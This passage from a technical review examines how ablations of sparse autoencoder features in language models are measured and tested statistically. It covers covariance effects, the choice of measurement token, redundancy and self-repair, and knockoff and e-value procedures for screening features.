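Wang and colleagues also checked whether the effect came from features that are active on almost any question. They left out every feature that was shared on more than 90% of a dataset's questions. An average of 87% of the effect remained across the models and the three multiple-choice datasets, but only 30% remained for Llama on LogiQA. In that case, much of the effect may come from features that support answering in general.

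### Firing where the model is sensitive

Features matched on both firing rate and edit size can still differ in where they fire. The covariance term in the formula from Guo and colleagues captures this. For an ablation at one position, with z for the feature's activation and g for the output's sensitivity (its rise per unit of activation), the formula is approximately

average effect = −(mean of z) × (mean of g) − cov(z, g)

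The covariance is positive when the feature tends to fire where the sensitivity is high.

Suppose there are ten prompts and the output is the log-probability of the right answer. The sensitivity is 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.02 on the other nine, so its mean is 0.038. A feature fires only on the first prompt, with an activation of 10, so its mean activation is 1. A control has the same sensitivities and also fires once with an activation of 10, but on the second prompt.

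| | Feature | Control |
|---|---|---|
| −(mean of z) × (mean of g) | −0.038 | −0.038 |
| −cov(z, g) | −0.162 | +0.018 |
| Average effect | −0.200 | −0.020 |

The two have the same firing rate and edit size, yet ablating the feature does ten times as much damage. Dividing by edit size doesn't change this ratio. If the claim is that the model needs the feature, the covariance should count as part of the effect, since a feature is useful partly because it fires at the right time. Testing whether the feature's *direction* is special requires the same-position control suggested for the Pythia experiment.

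Guo and colleagues also show when the covariance is larger than the product of the means:

|covariance| / |product of means| = |correlation of z and g| × CV(z) × CV(g)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. In the example, the correlation is 1, CV(z) is 3 and CV(g) is 1.42, so the covariance is 4.3 times as large as the product. For a feature that fires on a share r of prompts, always with the same strength,

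CV(z) = √((1 − r)/r)

The coefficient of variation (CV) of a feature's firing indicator is 1 if the feature fires on half of the prompts, 10 if it fires on 1% and 32 if it fires on 0.1%. For the 0.1% feature, with CV(g) = 1, a correlation of 0.05 makes the covariance 1.6 times as large as the product of the two averages. An estimate based only on those averages could then have the wrong sign.

The covariance was the larger term for between 17% and 52% of the features that Guo and colleagues selected by their statistical score. On the two Gemma models, the shares were 34% and 39%. They fell to 3–4% under a second selection rule, which considered only features that fired at the final position of at least 10% of prompts. This fits the idea that rare firing is the cause, although the second rule also ranked features by a different score.

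The formula applies to measures such as logits and log-probabilities. It is of little use for KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the unedited activations, so the first-order effect of any edit is zero.

### Which token to measure

In Noël's data, a typical feature fired at dozens to hundreds of positions. Many studies measure a feature's effect at only one position, usually the token where it fires most strongly. A feature's activations depend on the dictionary, so two dictionaries with nearly the same feature can put its maximum on different tokens. A difference between their results may then partly reflect where in the text the effect was measured.

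To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six Top-K autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and six on Gemma-3-1B. All six in a group started from the same random values, so feature 500, for example, began as the same direction in each. One autoencoder in each group was the reference. Of the other five, one used a lower learning rate, one used half as many active features, one was trained on the text in a different order, and two had their decoder directions held close to their starting values, one more strongly than the other.

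On 384 sequences of evaluation text, only 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B had the same strongest token in two dictionaries, averaged over pairs. Random selection from the positions where the feature fires in each dictionary would produce a match about 3.5% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, so the strongest tokens are related even though they usually differ. More text lowers the match rate because it adds candidate tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536.

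Google's released dictionaries agree more often, though still not reliably. Noël compared six of them for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, pairing features by the similarity of their decoder directions. Between 30% and 48% of the paired features had the same strongest token, depending on which two dictionaries were compared. Even among near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, at most 60.2% did.

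The choice of token can distort a comparison between dictionaries. Suppose feature X has an effect of 2 in one dictionary and 1 in another, while feature Y has an effect of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The two features have the same average effect, and so do the two dictionaries, so all of the variation is a *feature-by-dictionary interaction*. A reader would take this to mean that which feature matters more depends on the dictionary, but if the researcher measured each feature at a different token in each dictionary, the interaction could come from the tokens.

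Noël estimated this interaction twice for the same features. In one version each dictionary used its own strongest tokens, and in the other all six used the same tokens:

| Model | Features | Interaction, own tokens | Interaction, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% of variance | 2.4% |

The method sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0% means the interaction was too small to detect. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël measured each dictionary only at its own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but withdrew that claim after this experiment.

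The rule for choosing shared tokens could have made the result look better than it was. It ranked tokens by the lowest activation among the six dictionaries, which favours tokens where all six fire strongly. Noël therefore wrote down a prediction and tested a second rule, which took the strongest tokens from every dictionary and kept those where all six fired. The interaction was again 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B, but 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. The correction clearly works on the first model, but about half of the improvement on the second depended on the rule. The experiment covers only features that fire at shared tokens in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of those evaluated on one model and 35% on the other.

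An interaction of 7.6% or 11.9% is a modest share of the variance. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B with 96 sequences, differences between tokens for the same feature and dictionary accounted for much more, 67.4%. Position in the text, activation strength and activation rank together explained only 0.5% of those differences. The paper doesn't make clear whether the effects in that analysis were already divided by edit size. If they weren't, this is evidence against proportionality, because stronger firing of the same feature did not predict a larger effect. However, the analysis used only each feature's strongest tokens, so the range of activation strengths was narrow.

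Averaging over all the tokens where a feature fires, or over a random sample of them, avoids relying on one token. The average still depends partly on the dictionary, because each dictionary determines where its features fire.

### What papers report

Noël checked five papers that ablate single features and measure the size of the effect. Four are from 2023 and 2024, and the fifth is the study of single-token features by Cho and colleagues. None reported dividing the effect by the length of the edit, and only one gave a measurement position, a single token chosen by hand. The audit covers only what the papers state, so the researchers may have used controls they didn't describe. Its entry for Cho and colleagues seems too harsh, because they did describe averaging over the positions where each feature fired.

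The proposed reporting protocol has four main items:

1. Report the position of the measurement and the number of positions per feature.
2. Report the effect per unit of edit length, not the raw effect.
3. Leave out special tokens, such as the marker that opens each text, and check how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rest.
4. Report the range of results across reasonable training choices, not a single comparison.

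The third item matters because the opening marker has an unusually large activation vector that autoencoders reconstruct badly. For one released dictionary, including the marker lowered the share of variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5, which is worse than always predicting the average.

For the fourth, Noël compared the reference dictionary with the two whose decoder directions had stayed near their random starting values. The reference dictionary's features had 1.11 times the effect of one (interval 0.98 to 1.27) and 1.36 times the effect of the other (1.24 to 1.58). Only the second comparison shows a clear benefit from training the directions freely, so a paper that reported just one of them could reach either conclusion.

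The second item would be safer if it also included the raw effect and the edit length. Dividing the effect by the edit length is correct only if effects grow in proportion to that length. With all three numbers, a reader could try a different correction and see whether the sign changes.

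## Name features in GPT-2: contribution without necessity

Noël compared an ablation's effect with the size of the edit, but whether a feature is necessary depends on whether the effect is large enough to erase the right answer's lead. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 Small that each respond to one person's name. Ablating one of them weakens the model's preference for that name, but the model still nearly always gives the right answer. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary, and that the model has redundant ways to reach it. The evidence for a contribution is good, but the experiment didn't really test redundancy.

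### The experiment

The task, taken from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, is to name the person who receives something. Munigety's prompts use 16 names, seven places and seven objects. An answer counts as correct if the right name has a higher logit than the giver's name, even if another word ranks above both. By this measure, GPT-2 got every prompt right, with an average lead of 3.7 logits.

Munigety trained a small autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token in layer 9. About 87 features were active on each prompt. For every name, at least one feature had an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer, and 7 or less when it was the giver's name.

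Munigety ablated ten of these features one at a time. On prompts where the feature's own name was the right answer, the lead fell by 0.67 logits on average, and on other prompts it hardly changed. Removing several features at once gave these results over all prompts:

| Features removed | Average lead (logits) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
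| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The selectivity comes largely from where the features fire. When John is the right answer, the "Mary" feature is barely active, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. The study had no control features. Subtracting some of the other 80 or so features active on a "Mary" prompt might lower the lead just as much, so the 0.67 shows that the feature contributes, but not that its contribution is unusual.

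The figure also varies between experiments and with the wording of the prompts. In a later experiment on the same kind of prompt, the average drop was 0.89, and the drop for the "Sid" feature was 0.85 instead of 0.34. When Munigety reworded the prompts ("it was John who handed a drink to"), the average fell to 0.42 and Sid's to 0.08, although the features still fired strongly. A researcher using only the reworded prompts might have concluded that the "Sid" feature has no effect.

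Munigety also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With ten features, the p-value is about 0.09. Munigety writes that the three most selective features have the three smallest effects, but in the paper's table the third smallest effect belongs to the "Dan" feature, which is the least selective of the ten.

### Logits or accuracy

A lead of 3.71 logits makes the right name about 41 times as probable as the other one. The ablation reduces the lead by 0.67 logits, which halves that ratio to about 21, but it changes the answer only on prompts where the lead was smaller than the reduction.

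The same loss of 0.67 logits would have flipped a third of the answers if the leads had been spread evenly between 0 and 2 logits. Accuracy therefore depends on how hard the prompts are as well as on the feature. We can use the logit difference to test whether the feature contributes, and accuracy to test whether the answer on these prompts depends on it.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image classifier. Suppressing single features slightly lowered the evidence for the correct class but never changed the prediction.

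Accuracy is also a coarse measure. One wrong answer among 64 prompts would give an accuracy of 98.4%, with a 95% interval for the error rate from almost zero to 8.4%.

### Why removing fifteen features was a weak test

Each of the ten features corresponds to a different name. On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", the features for Carol, David and the other names are nearly inactive, so removing all ten removes roughly one active feature.

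If the 16 names are equally common as answers, and removing each of the ten features lowers the lead by 0.67 logits on that feature's own prompts, then removing all ten should lower the average lead by 0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42 logits. The observed drop was 0.39, so the joint ablation mostly repeated the single ablations on different prompts. By contrast, the nine features that Hoang and colleagues removed together all fired on the same prompts, and accuracy fell to 18.4%.

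A lead of about three logits remains after the ablation, so something other than the ablated feature must still carry the name. Other features at the same position may do so. Attention heads in later layers may also contribute, because the ablation edits only the last token and they can still copy the name from its original place in the sentence. To find out, a researcher would have to remove several features that are active on the *same* prompt.

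Munigety found that one general feature was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, names that were not in the autoencoder's training prompts. This feature was not among the ten. If it also fires for Mary, removing it together with the "Mary" feature would be a real test of redundancy.

### Comparing joint and single effects

A joint-ablation test removes features A and B separately, then together, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. Three simple cases, with effects in logits:

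| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| A works only through B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Single ablations miss the model's dependence only in the second case, where the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects. In the third case, removing either feature breaks the same chain, so also removing the other does no further harm.

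The comparison needs a scale on which independent contributions add up, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that separate effects on the loss need not add. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and two independent features contribute 2 each. Removing one raises the loss by 0.11 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.67, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The effects add exactly on the logit scale, but a researcher who measured only the loss would wrongly conclude that the features back each other up.

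Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ran joint ablations on Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. He removed features in eight groups of three and measured the change in features of a later layer, in standard deviations (d). The ratio was

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

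It averaged 0.59 for the seven groups whose features relate to the same biological process. An earlier study found 0.74 for pairs of features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94% of 5,000 measurements and larger in only seven measurements. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, and that the redundancy increases as more features are removed.

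A ratio below 1 fits the third row of the table better than it fits features that can replace each other. Each group contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the earlier features may act partly through the later ones. A pure chain would give 0.50 for pairs and 0.33 for triples, so the ratio can fall without growing redundancy.

Taking absolute values also lowers the ratio. If A raises a later feature by 1 and B lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing and the ratio is zero, even though the two effects are additive. Noise inflates the denominator too, because each |d| is positive even when the true effect is zero, and a triple has three such terms. The one group that mixed two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, so the shortfall is not specific to features with a shared function. The study does show that single effects overlap, and that adding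 them up would overstate what the features do together.

### Backups and self-repair

GPT-2 does have components that compensate when others are removed on the name task. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the lead by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as in the second row of the table.

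Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of one component at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

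As a control, the experiment also used the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that were most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The same method would work for features, but the experiment tested only heads.

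Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the earlier explanations. One is normalisation, which rescales the activation vector to a standard length. When an ablation shortens the vector, rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Another is that a small number of late neurons normally oppose an earlier component and stop when it is removed.

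Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is of the second kind. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the lead of the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal from its normal value (a dose of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict (−1). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

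contribution = own part + slope × dose

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, the own part is −0.33 logits and the slope is −0.73. The neuron therefore lowers the lead by 1.06 logits in the normal model but by only 0.33 at the neutral dose, which recovers 0.73 logits of whatever the lead lost. This happens only because the neuron opposes a weaker signal less, although it looks like repair. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

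The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker, since a curve predicted the intermediate doses better. But the response is gradual, which counts against a backup that switches on only after a failure. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten later heads fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes. A head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to give had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. If compensation is usually gradual, researchers could detect it with small edits before removing anything, whereas a dormant backup would show up only after the removal.

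This work also shows that setting an activation to zero doesn't always remove its information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 5, and zero is five times as far from it as 4 is, so zeroing the neuron pushes the model hard towards "false". Munigety's name features are close to zero when another name is the answer, so zeroing one gives it roughly the value it would have on such a prompt.

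Some cancellation happens without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, and the correction grew with the size of the earlier contribution. Removing a feature that one layer writes would therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, so the net effect would be smaller than expected from the edit alone. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this doesn't explain Munigety's result.

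### Features that never fire

Ablating a feature also has no effect if the feature doesn't fire on the test inputs, as when the "starts with S" feature didn't fire on "short". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this problem in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 input features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two Top-K autoencoders on it, a good one with four active features per input and a weak one with 13. He matched each true feature to the dictionary feature with the most similar decoder direction, then presented each true feature alone 500 times.

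In the weak autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired. Only one of the 17 passed Bal's threshold for successful recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true feature; its similarity was 0.92. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed this threshold were inert, but 77% is 17 out of all 22 matches. In the good autoencoder, two of the 22 never fired, and both had similarities above 0.9999.

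Bal later retrained both autoencoders with tighter control of randomness. In the weak autoencoder, 18 matches passed the threshold, and three of them never fired. The earlier training runs had recovered only 11% of the true features on average, so the second "weak" autoencoder was much better than the first. The rate of 17 in 22 comes from one training run.

Most of the near-perfect but silent matches occur because the toy network stores some pairs of features on one axis, pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder learns a single direction for the axis, and because its activations can't be negative, the learned feature fires for one member of the pair and is silent for the other. The similarity score ignores the sign, so both members appear to have a match. Ablating the silent feature changes nothing, but adding its direction with the sign reversed strongly raises that other member's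 output, so a zero effect under ablation doesn't mean that the direction has no influence.

In the other failures, the decoder direction is roughly right but the feature keeps losing the competition for the limited number of active places.

Bal also tested a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Only seven had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven never fired. The 95% interval for one in seven runs from 0.4% to 58%, so we can't say how common the problem is in real dictionaries. Each concept had only eight positive prompts, and a feature that fires on 30% of such prompts would not fire on any of the eight about 6% of the time.

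Munigety's ten features fired on every tested prompt with their own name as the answer, so this problem doesn't arise there.

### What a null result supports

A test can also lack the power to detect a real effect, especially after a correction for many comparisons. Besides running a positive control, the researcher can use a confidence interval to see how large an effect the test could have missed. Suppose the effect of an ablation averages zero across the prompts tested, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. With 25 independent prompts, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 logits, so an average effect of 0.3 remains possible and it would be a mistake to report "no effect". With 400 prompts, the interval is about ±0.1, which rules out an average effect as large as the one Munigety found.

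The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Count how often the feature fires at the edited positions, and record the edit size. If it rarely fires there, the claim is untested.
2. Measure the effect on a graded scale such as the logit difference, with an interval and a positive control.
3. Remove the feature together with others that are active on the same inputs, and compare the joint effect with the sum. Do the same with matched control sets, since removing more features usually does more damage.
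4. Repeat the single ablation while holding later components at their normal outputs. If an effect now appears, compensation was hiding it.

After the first two checks, a researcher can say that removing this feature, at this layer and on these inputs, changes the lead by less than a stated amount when the rest of the model can adjust. If accuracy is also unchanged, within its own interval, the researcher can conclude that the feature isn't necessary for answering these prompts. That conclusion holds even if a backup is found, because a feature that something else can replace isn't necessary. A backup would refute the stronger claim that the feature plays no part, so that claim also needs the last two checks.

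Even then, the conclusion covers only the backups that the search could have found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for distinguishing living from non-living things, then ran the same search on what was left and found almost nothing in any of four models. The paper concludes that its procedure reveals no strong, compact backup, but that a backup might still exist in a much larger set of connections, or appear with different data or a different objective.

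## Screening a whole dictionary: knockoffs and sequential tests

Munigety tested ten features, few enough to examine one at a time. A dictionary holds thousands, and a Bonferroni correction across all of them misses most effects of moderate size. Two recent proposals limit the false discovery rate instead, so a researcher accepts a few false positives in order to find more real effects. One uses synthetic copies of the features as controls and tests whether each feature is associated with a label. The other tests the effect of ablation and allows the researcher to stop collecting data at any time.

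### Knockoffs

Suppose feature A fires on praise, and feature B tends to fire in the same sentences but adds no information beyond A's about whether a review is positive. Shuffling B's values across sentences gives a control with exactly B's firing rate, but it also breaks B's correlation with A. The real B will therefore predict the label better than the shuffled one and will look important.

A *knockoff* is a synthetic copy that keeps these correlations. The "Model-X" version of the method comes from *Panning for Gold* (2016), and Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. Knockoffs must meet two conditions:

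- Swapping any of the features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged. B's knockoff is therefore as correlated with A as B is.
- Given the real features, the knockoffs carry no further information about the label. This holds automatically if the researcher makes them without looking at the labels.

The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that favours coefficients of zero, and compared each feature's coefficient with its knockoff's:

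W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the information in the other features, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. For a target false discovery rate q, the researcher finds the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

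and selects every feature with W ≥ t. Suppose q is 0.2 and ten features have W values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05. At t = 0.4 the ratio is 1/6, or 0.17, which is low enough. At t = 0.2 it is 2/7, or 0.29, and it stays above 0.2 for all smaller values, so the rule selects six features.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule selects either nothing or at least 1/q features, where q is the target rate. When q is 0.1, the minimum is ten. The method is therefore unsuitable for a label related to only three or four features.

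### 129 of 512 features in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar used a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations reliably requires more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 with the highest average activation, which favours features that fire often. Seven of the ten features with the largest W fire on more than half of the sentences.

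At a target rate of 0.1, the rule selected 129 features, with t = 0.158. If the method's assumptions hold, the expected share of false positives is at most 10%, or about 13 features. This guarantee is about the average over repetitions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that a researcher can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The knockoffs contain random noise, and the paper reports one random seed, so another draw could select a somewhat different set.

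The procedure limits false positives but not misses, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. Features with no signal should split about evenly between positive and negative, so the surplus of 152 positives suggests that at least about 150 features carry some signal.

Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading. But the method depends on useless features having negative values by chance, so the most negative ones may just be noise.

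The reported separation between selected and rejected features is also weak evidence, because any sorting by W produces a gap. The average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and the standardised difference between the two groups is 1.79. If all 512 values were noise from a normal distribution, the average of the top quarter would be about 2.0 times the average size of the rest, and the standardised difference would be about 2.7, which is larger than the paper's.

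### The Gaussian approximation

Model-X knockoffs work for any relationship between the features and the label, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar treated it as a multivariate Gaussian, so the knockoffs match only the features' averages, variances and correlations.

Sparse features are far from Gaussian. Feature 26,371, which has the third-largest W, fires on 5.2% of sentences. Its average activation is 0.161 over all sentences and about 3.1 when it fires. A normal variable with the same overall average and at least the same spread would be negative on at least about 41% of sentences, while the real feature is never negative and is usually zero. We could easily tell such a copy from the original, so the swapping condition fails.

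This can create false positives. Suppose a review's label depends on *whether* feature A fires, but A's strength varies a lot. Feature B fires in the same sentences with constant strength. B adds no information about the label once A's activation is known, but in a linear regression it indicates whether A fires better than A's activation does. A Gaussian knockoff of B has the right correlation with A but not the same pattern of zeros, so B will tend to score higher than its knockoff.

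The approximation can also reduce power. In Enkhbayar's construction, the covariance between a feature and its knockoff is the feature's variance minus a constant s, the same for all features. The constant can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is close to zero when one feature is nearly a linear combination of others. Each knockoff is then almost a duplicate of its feature, so a useful feature has little advantage over its knockoff. The paper gives an upper limit for s (0.95) but not the value used.

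A researcher could measure the damage from this kind of misspecification without further model runs. They would keep the real activations, generate artificial labels that depend on 50 chosen features, run the procedure many times, and count how many of the selected features are not among the 50. *Panning for Gold* includes preliminary simulations of this kind, but separate ones are needed for sparse activations.

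### Association with the label

Even with perfect knockoffs, the test only checks whether a feature is associated with the label people gave the sentence. The model might not use the feature at all. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association doesn't imply causal importance.

The two can diverge widely, as Guo and colleagues found when they used linear probes to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the log-probability of the model's answer. Among features whose ablation had some effect, the probes got the direction right for only 17% to 35%, depending on the model. These figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Predictions from the model's gradient were right for 91% to 97%. One backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of ablating every feature in the dictionary, so screening with the gradient takes little compute.

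### E-values and betting

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML workshop poster, July 2026) tests ablation effects directly, using *e-values* in place of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. The probability that it reaches 20 under the null is at most 1/20, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1.

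We can think of an e-value as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 unit and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to multiply the money by 20.

For ablations, the game could work as follows. For each prompt, the researcher runs the model with and without the feature and records the drop D in the probability of the right answer, which lies between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that D is zero or negative on average. Before each prompt, the researcher chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and then updates the capital:

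new capital = old capital × (1 + λD)

With a stake of 0.5 and drops of 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the capital goes from 1 to 1.20, 1.14, 1.31 and 1.44. The capital would pass 20 after 32 prompts if every drop were 0.2, and after 302 prompts if every drop were 0.02. Real drops vary, which slows the growth.

The running capital is an *e-process*, meaning that its expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. An ordinary p-value lacks this guarantee. A researcher who runs a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of about 19%.

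The guarantee holds only if each new prompt is a fair test given the earlier ones. Drawing prompts independently from a large population meets this condition, but testing fifty variants of one sentence does not, because the first few results largely predict the rest.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives an idea of how many prompts such a test needs. It uses the same kind of betting to test how much of GPT-2 Small's performance on the name task returns when researchers restore a group of attention heads in a corrupted run. For a group of 13 heads, betting needed 102 prompts to establish that average recovery was at least 90%, while an older bound that uses only the number of observations and their range needed 1,875.

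Betting also saves computation on rare features. When the feature is inactive on a prompt, D is exactly zero and the capital doesn't change, so the researcher can skip the ablated run. A rare feature needs more prompts to reach a given e-value, but not necessarily more ablated runs.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. With m features and a target rate q, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

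k-th largest e-value ≥ m / (qk)

The top k features are the discoveries. For five features and q = 0.05:

| Rank k | e-value | Threshold 5/(0.05k) | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | no |
| 4 | 27 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | no |

As in the original procedure, the third feature counts despite missing its own threshold, so there are four discoveries. A Bonferroni correction would require each feature to have an e-value of at least 100 and would select only one.

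The guarantee holds under any dependence between the features. Every selected feature has an e-value of at least m/(qk), so 1/k is at most q/m times its e-value. The share of false positives is the sum of 1/k over the selected features whose null hypothesis is true, which is at most q/m times the sum of all the true nulls' e-values. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so if m₀ nulls are true, the expected share of false positives is at most q × m₀/m. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) also shows this.

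Expected values can be added without assuming independence. With no assumption about dependence, the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would guarantee only that the false discovery rate is at most about 53% for 24,576 features. But Wang and Ramdas point out that p-values often give more powerful tests than e-values when the p-values' assumptions hold.

E-values are also easy to combine across studies. If a feature has an e-value of 3 in a first study and 8 in a second study on new prompts, their product is 24, which passes the threshold of 20 for a single test. The product is still valid even if the second researcher ran the study because of the first result.

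### Khera's results

On a synthetic task where the truly important features are known, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target rate of 5%. It found features in proportion to the size of their causal effects. The guarantee allows an average of up to 5% false discoveries, so making none suggests that the procedure is conservative.

For GPT-2 Small, Khera tested 89 candidate features on the indirect-object task and selected six. The e-BH rule requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. This is a helpful check, but its value depends on how many of the other 83 candidates also have interpretations that fit.

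Gaussian knockoffs selected no features on the same data, possibly because of the threshold rule rather than poor features or a poor Gaussian approximation. If Khera used the rule described above with the same 5% target, knockoffs had to select at least 20 features or none, so they could not have selected a set of six. The two methods also test different hypotheses, so they could disagree even if both worked perfectly.

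The same caution applies to comparing Khera's six features with the 146 that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found on the same model and task, because the 146 passed a test for association with failure.

Given enough data, trivial effects also become significant in this test, because well-chosen stakes eventually push the capital past any threshold. An analyst can prevent this by stating a minimum effect c in advance and betting on D − c instead of D. With c = 0.05, large capital is evidence that ablating the feature lowers the probability of the right answer by more than five percentage points on average.

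### Adding a matched control

The bet itself could include a matched control, to test whether the feature contributes more than a similar one. This is an inference from the methods above, not a published design, although *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses betting to compare two explanations on the same inputs.

For each prompt, the researcher would ablate the feature in one run and the control in another, and bet on the difference in damage:

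(p intact − p without feature) − (p intact − p without control) = p without control − p without feature

Here p is the probability of the right answer. The intact run cancels out, so the test still needs only two runs per prompt, and the difference still lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the feature lowers p by 0.08 on every prompt and its control lowers it by 0.06. With a stake of 0.5, the test against the intact model passes 20 after 77 prompts, and the test against the control needs 302.

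If the control does not activate on these prompts, removing it leaves p unchanged and the comparison reduces to the uncontrolled test. The earlier advice on matching therefore still applies.

With several controls, such as the three per feature in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the researcher could draw one at random for each prompt and test whether the feature does more damage than the *average* control. That is a low standard, because with enough prompts perhaps half of all comparable features would meet it. A stricter version runs a separate e-process against each control and uses the smallest e-value. This needs no extra correction, because the feature must do more damage than every control.

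The stricter result would still apply only to those three controls. A claim about comparable features in general needs many random draws, as in the rank test on Hoang and colleagues' matched sets.

### Which method to use

| | Bonferroni or Holm | Knockoffs | e-BH on ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limited | Probability of any false positive | Expected share of false positives | Expected share of false positives |
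| Dependence between features | Any | Any that the knockoffs reproduce | Any |
| Model runs for m features and n texts | n for associations, n(m + 1) for ablations | n | At most n(m + 1), fewer with early stopping |
| Claim supported | Depends on the test | Association with a label, given the other features | Ablation lowers the score on average |

Ablating features takes far more runs than recording their activations. A single run gives the activations of every feature, so Enkhbayar needed only one run for each of 4,096 sentences. Ablating each of the 512 features on every sentence would take about 2.1 million more runs, or fewer if the researcher skipped sentences where the feature is inactive. Ablating each of the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 audit on just 300 prompts would take up to 7.4 million runs.

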